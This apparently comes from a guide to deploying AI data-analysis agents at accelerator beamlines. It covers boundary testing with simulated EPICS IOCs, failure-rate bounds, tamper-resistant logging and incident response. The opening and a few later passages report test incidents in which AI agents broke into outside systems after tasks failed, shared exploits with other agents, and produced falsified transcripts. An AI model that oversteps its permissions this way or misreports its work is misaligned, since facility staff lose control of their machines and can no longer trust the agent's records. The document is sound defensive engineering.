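Plotting magnet currents is a very different task for an agent from breaking into software. OpenAI's tests also let agents use far more computation than its commercial products allow, and the research model behind most of the attack was not for sale. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that attacks on outside systems were more than a hundred times less likely when it ran the same tests with the instructions and software of its commercial products. Anthropic considers its models' behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks them to attack anything.

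Break-ins were rare even in the security tests, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. This rate can't be used to estimate the risk at a beamline, because it leaves out the later discoveries and everything less serious than a break-in, and the tasks have little in common with data analysis. Neither company gives a rate for ordinary analysis work.

The first attempts to misuse Artifactory began with a spreadsheet and a missing protein file. They happened during training runs of unreleased models, so they do not show that a commercial model would do the same. But missing files are familiar at any beamline, where a script may need a calibration file that nobody copied. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part in the July intrusion, although without its usual safeguards. Anthropic admits that its tests before release gave no warning of behaviour this severe. The Decoder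 reports that METR has documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies in addition to the published ones.

A deliberate break-in by a facility's analysis agent therefore seems unlikely, but nobody has measured how unlikely. The stronger reason to fix these weaknesses is that most of them can cause harm without a deliberate break-in. Too many requests can bring down a shared package server, as happened on 4 July. One default setting in a Python package can send a visitor's data to a stranger's website over a connection that staff believe is closed. Closing that connection takes very little effort.

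Impossible tasks also deserve attention. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task.

Analysis agents should have an easy and acceptable way to give up. If a calibration file is missing, the agent could call a tool that reports the file's name to beamline staff, saves the work so far and ends the run. The job service would record this as a normal outcome, and the instructions would tell the agent to prefer it to a workaround. A retry limit would stop an agent that keeps trying anyway. The tool doesn't replace the sandbox or access controls, but it removes a common reason for agents to test them. It also gets the missing file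 to the group sooner.

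## Test the boundaries and monitor them in use

Anthropic believed that its test machines had no internet connection, but a single attempt to connect from inside would have shown that they did. A facility can avoid the same mistake by testing each boundary against a simulated control system before it connects an agent to real hardware.

### Build the test system

Osprey includes a mock connector that returns values for any PV name, even an invented one. It is useful for developing an agent, but it bypasses EPICS, so it cannot show whether a gateway or an IOC would refuse a write. Acceptance tests need the real sandbox, gateway software and rules files, connected to a simulated IOC on a network with no route to the machine.

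Osprey can generate a simulated IOC. According to its *Soft IOC Custom Backends*, staff can program the IOC so that readings drift, settings respond realistically and faults occur at chosen moments. Another option is caproto, a Python library for writing EPICS servers. Its *Input-Output Controllers (IOCs)* shows a function that prints a PV's name and new value when a client sets that PV.

Such a list shows whether a write reached the IOC, which an error message in the script can't prove. However, an IOC written in Python may not apply EPICS access rules, so tests of those rules need to run on the same server software as the real machine.

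Giving the simulated PVs their own prefix makes the test rules slightly different from the production rules, so testing could miss a mistake in the production rules. Staff can generate both sets of rules from one template in which only the prefix changes.

### Test each layer on its own

A write that Osprey's text check rejects never reaches the gateway, so one refused script tests only one layer. To test the others, staff have to bypass or loosen the earlier layers. They can avoid the text check by starting a small test program by hand inside the read container. They can also loosen the simulated IOC's rules while testing the gateway, and the gateway's rules while testing the IOC. Staff do all of this only on the test system.

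| Test | Expected result | What a wrong result indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Read the simulated beam current from the read container | The value matches the simulator's | A wrong address, a PV missing from the gateway's list, or a stopped simulator |
| Submit a script with an obvious write in `readonly` mode | Osprey rejects it before it starts | The text check is off, or its list of patterns is incomplete |
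| Contact the write gateway from the read container | No connection | The firewall permits the whole host instead of one port |
| Write through the read gateway, with the IOC's rules loosened | The gateway refuses, and the IOC records no write | The gateway has loaded its default rules |
| Write through the read gateway, with the gateway's rules loosened | The IOC refuses | An older rule lets everyone write, or the record is in the default group |
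| Stop the read container and submit an analysis script | The agent gets an error | Osprey has fallen back to local execution |
| Switch off writes, then try a `readwrite` script and `channel_write` | Osprey blocks both | One of the two paths avoids the master switch |
| Switch on writes, then request a value beyond its limit by both paths | The value never reaches the simulated device | The limits apply to only one path |
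| Contact an unlisted address, by number and by name | Both attempts fail | An open network route, or working DNS |
| Overwrite, rename and delete a dummy raw file | Every attempt fails, and the checksum stays the same | A writable mount or loose file permissions |
| Exceed the memory, process, disk and time limits in turn | The limit holds, and a neighbouring job continues | The computing centre has not switched on enforcement, or the timer runs inside the sandbox |

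Each test that checks whether the boundary refuses a write should be paired with one that sends the same write through the write-enabled channel, where it should succeed. If both writes fail, the simulator may be down, so the refusal isn't evidence that the boundary works.

The limit test uses both paths because Osprey's limits hook covers only `channel_write`. The script should also try a direct EPICS call, which bypasses Osprey's write function.

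For the network test, staff can set up a small server at an unlisted address and first confirm that another computer can reach it. A public website is a poor substitute, because an outage there would look like a working firewall.

Staff should repeat the write tests over every route a client can use to connect. On the EPICS mailing list in March 2026, a user described a PV Access gateway that accepted reads over two connection routes but writes over only one. Michael Davidsaver replied that the routes should not differ, and asked what the gateway's `asTest` call showed. This call is useful in any test because it returns the identity the gateway would use for its access decisions. Upgrading the gateway did not remove the error, according to a later message. Although this fault blocked writes the user wanted, a test over a single route could also miss the reverse fault, which would let an agent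 write.

This gateway also has a `readOnly` setting that rejects all writes and remote procedure calls, even those the rules files permit. The setting is off by default, according to *PVA Gateway*, so a facility has to switch it on for the agent's read gateway.

Once the simulator tests pass, staff can repeat some of them on a production IOC without moving anything. *Record simulation* describes a mode in which EPICS records bypass the hardware and use substitute values. Developers have to add support for this mode to each record that accesses hardware, so staff should check that every such record has it before they send the first test write.

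### Repeat the tests after every change

Firewalls and gateways don't depend on the model, so a fixed script can test them in a few minutes. Staff should run it after every change to the agent software, the containers, the network or the access rules. When the model changes, staff also have to run the agent on a set of typical requests, because the new model may choose `readwrite` more often or stop asking for confirmation.

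The model can change without anyone planning it. Du and colleagues suggest that an agent could switch to a local model when its preferred inference service is unreachable, and that the user should know about the switch or approve it. The fallback model should pass the same tests as the preferred one in advance, since the switch may well happen at night with only a visitor at the beamline.

A facility can enforce retesting with a checksum of the whole configuration, including the model's name and version. The write service compares this checksum with that of the last configuration that passed and keeps writes disabled if they differ. Outside providers can still update a model without changing its name, so the agent tests should also run on a schedule.

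### How much clean trials prove

Suppose an agent works through 300 requests on the test system and never attempts a forbidden write. If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n
```

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Thirty clean trials give a bound of about 10%, 300 give 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%.

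The actual failure rate may be far below the bound. But an agent that fails on average once in 200 requests would still complete all 300 trials without a failure about 22% of the time. At a facility with 200 agent sessions a week, a failure rate of 1% per session would mean an average of two failures a week.

If one of the 300 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Staff should then fix the cause and start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

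The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Sending the same write request to the same gateway 300 times provides almost no evidence beyond the first attempt, because unchanged software normally gives the same response. The test requests need to vary as real ones do, with different users, devices and wording, and sometimes with missing files.

The bound assumes that trials are drawn at random from a fixed set of situations. This assumption fails when an agent adapts, because the agent can use the error message from a refusal to choose its next attempt. A boundary may block 999 of 1,000 kinds of request, and an ordinary test may never include the one it allows. An agent that searches can find that request and then use it every time. At OpenAI, agents also left what they had found for other agents.

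Even an agent that learns nothing from its failed attempts can succeed through repetition. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an agent that makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

In the test of forbidden-command lists that Rashidi cites, a language model proposed ways around the lists, and the researchers ran its proposals in a sandbox. Many of the lists that failed the test may have worked for months in ordinary use.

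Staff can search in the same way on the test system, by hand or with an agent that has permission to look for gaps. This gives them a list of weaknesses to fix. If the list is empty, they know only that this search found nothing in the time it had, and they can't estimate a failure rate from that. Limiting retries and using a sandbox without a network interface help more, because they reduce what the agent can try.

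### An evaluation on virtual instruments

Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, ran agents on simulated laboratory equipment. Their software, instrMCP, connects a coding agent to instruments through a Jupyter notebook that the scientist can also edit. It has three privilege levels:

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
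| `safe` | Query instruments, read the database and inspect the notebook |
| `unsafe` | Also edit and run notebook code, after the scientist approves each action in a dialog |
| `dangerous` | The same, with automatic approval |

Before notebook code runs, a scanner checks it for shell commands, calls that evaluate text as code or start other programs, and changes to the environment. Like Osprey's pattern detection, the scanner can miss commands in an unfamiliar form. Cai and colleagues write that they have not tested it against deliberate evasion, and they rely on containers for stronger isolation.

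The agents had to complete 37 tasks based on real measurements in condensed-matter physics. In one, the agent scanned a crystal surface, counted its atomic steps and measured their height. The virtual instruments mostly calculated their readings from recorded data. The agents used eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in ten configurations, with five runs per task in each configuration, for 1,850 runs in total.

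The average score was 1.89 out of 4. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged highest at 2.22, followed by GPT-5.3-codex at 2.19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged lowest at 1.52. Only the top and bottom of the ranking differed reliably. A language model graded the runs. A second model regraded 207 of them and gave the same score 79% of the time. The test did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the scores may understate what agents can do now.

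Depending on the configuration, the agents met 70% to 83% of the measurement criteria but only 28% to 46% of the analysis criteria. Errors in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5% of the missing points. An agent can therefore pass every boundary test and still report a wrong number, so a facility should add old datasets with known answers to its acceptance tests.

Cai and colleagues then gave nine of the configurations clean data files and asked only for the analysis. Opus 4.6 met 79% of the analysis criteria, up from 46%, and GPT-5.3-codex met 81%, up from 44%. This setup both removed the measurement session and replaced the agent's own data, so the gain can't be credited to either change alone. Still, it suggests that running the analysis as a separate job, with files as its only input, may improve the results as well as protect the machine.

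The evaluation provides little evidence about safety. All 1,850 runs used `dangerous` mode, so nobody had to approve or refuse any action, and Cai and colleagues report no count of unsafe behaviour. Their software blocked agents from reading the answer files directly, and in some runs an attempt raised a permission error, so they could perhaps have logged and counted these attempts. The virtual instruments also leave out effects such as drift and the time each measurement takes.

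The runs in this design are not independent, because 50 runs share each task, so Cai and colleagues calculated their uncertainties from the 37 task averages. If a facility used the same design to look for forbidden writes and found none, counting all 1,850 runs would give an upper bound of 0.16%, while counting only the 37 tasks would give about 8%. The right figure lies somewhere between, depending on how similar the runs of one task are.

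InstrMCP also lets an agent define new tools during a session. The server saves these tools to disk and reloads them after a restart, and they can access the live instruments. For the benchmark, Cai and colleagues cleared the saved tools before each task. A facility that allows agents to define tools should treat every new tool as a configuration change and test it before use.

### Keep records outside the sandbox

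After the tests, the facility needs to know whether the boundaries still hold in daily use. Du and colleagues recommend recording who made each request, the tool, its arguments and result, the state of the lock and any operator override. For generated code, the record also needs the script itself or its checksum. An entry for one move in a scan might look like this, with invented values:

```
Time        02:17:31 UTC
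Caller      visitor 7731, run 4182
Model       name and version
Script      checksum 9f3c..., software image 12
Request     set sample_x to 16.0 mm
Approval    operator 12, 02:15:08, this run only
Lock        sample stage, held by run 4182
Result      accepted, measured position 15.98 mm
Override    none
```

Refused requests belong in the log too, since they are often the first sign of trouble. Passwords and keys do not.

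The falsified transcripts at OpenAI are one reason to have the services around the sandbox write these records. The job service can record which script it started, the gateway which writes it passed on, and the tool server what it returned. Each can send its entries to a separate log server that lets clients add entries but not edit or delete them. The agent's own summary is worth keeping, but only as a record of what the agent reported.

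The records must also be kept after the conversation ends. Du and colleagues point out that an agent may drop a late notification because the user has moved on, but the accepted request and its outcome must stay on file. They also recommend storing both when an event happened and when the software recorded it, so that investigators can distinguish what an operator knew at 02:17 from information that arrived ten minutes later.

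The same records help scientists repeat an analysis. Hellert and colleagues describe how Osprey saves a notebook and also registers each figure and file so that users can trace it to its origin. A notebook is easy to read, but people can edit its cells or run them out of order. With instrMCP, the scientist and the agent write in the same notebook, which is convenient but makes it a poor independent record. The log records the order of events and the exact version of each script.

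To repeat a result, a scientist should rerun the saved script on the same raw files and software image instead of asking the model for a new script. Staff can test the logs by repeating one old run each month from its log alone. If the numbers differ by more than rounding, the log is probably missing something, such as a parameter or a random seed.

### Choose which signs raise an alarm

Most refused requests will have ordinary causes, such as a misspelled PV name. If every refusal triggers an alarm, people will soon ignore the alarms. The table lists suggested first responses to the more important warning signs.

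| Sign | Possible harmless cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The write gateway passes on a write with no matching approval | A late log entry or a wrong clock | Revoke write access immediately |
| A raw or calibration file no longer matches its checksum | Staff replaced the file by hand | Stop every job that uses it |
| A write request reaches the read gateway | The text check missed a write inside a package | Stop the script and read it |
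| Code in the sandbox tries an unlisted address | A package is checking for updates | Stop the job and keep its files |
| One session produces several different refused requests | A missing file | End the session and ask the user |
| Expected log entries stop arriving | The log server is restarting | Disable writes until the entries return |

The last sign is easy to miss. Du and colleagues warn that an empty error log doesn't show that a system is healthy if the software that collects errors has stopped. They recommend checking separately that the agent is running and that its observations are arriving.

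A facility can test the boundary and its logging together by running a fixed program in the read container that tries once an hour to set a dummy PV that controls nothing. The gateway should refuse the request, and the refusal should appear in the log within a minute. Each successful test gives investigators a recent time when both worked. The alarm rules should treat only this program's exact request as the test, so that other write attempts still raise alarms.

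### The first hour after a suspected failure

If an alarm reports a write with no matching approval, the person on duty should first revoke the agent's write access, without waiting to find out whether the alarm is false. They can reset the PV that grants access, close the agent's write gateway and revoke its lock. If a script is moving hardware, they should also stop the movement and run the recovery procedure. Other users can keep working because their requests don't go through the agent's gateway.

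They then need to confirm that the revocation worked. Du and colleagues caution that a request to cancel an operation does not prove that it has stopped. A harmless test write through the closed channel should fail, and the device's measured position should stay constant.

Next, staff preserve the records. They disconnect the sandbox from the network and, if possible, pause it, because ending it erases its memory. They also have to stop automatic cleanup. In the tomography example, the scratch folder is deleted when the job ends, and it may hold the only copy of an intermediate file. Staff should copy the logs, the script, the notebook, the agent's conversation and the current configuration to storage that the agent's accounts can't reach. If the code may have taken over the host computer, they should disconnect it at the network switch, because commands typed on it may no longer work as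 they should.

Meanwhile, an operator checks the machine from the normal control-room displays. The operator compares the current values of the PVs on the write gateway's list, which are those the agent could set, with their archived values from before the suspicious run. The operator does the same for any PVs that change through internal links. The notes should distinguish PVs that were "checked and unchanged" from those the operator "could not check". After a setting is restored, Du and colleagues recommend a fresh measurement of the affected service, which for a corrector magnet would be the beam position.

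Write access should stay off until staff have found the cause, rebuilt whatever the code may have changed, and repeated the acceptance tests successfully. That will usually take much longer than an hour.

The visiting group, however, needs to know soon which data it can use. The doubtful period provisionally starts at the last successful hourly test, or earlier if the logs show signs of a problem before then. Raw files from before the period are usable if they still match their checksums. The group should not use results that the agent calculated during the period until someone has rerun the saved scripts on a clean system.

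For raw data recorded during the period, a matching checksum shows that the file has not changed since the detector wrote it, but the instrument may have been in the wrong state at the time. If an unapproved write shifted the X-ray energy at 02:17, every later image was taken at the wrong energy. The group may be able to correct for this if the archive recorded the actual energy, but otherwise the group should repeat the measurement while it still has beam time.
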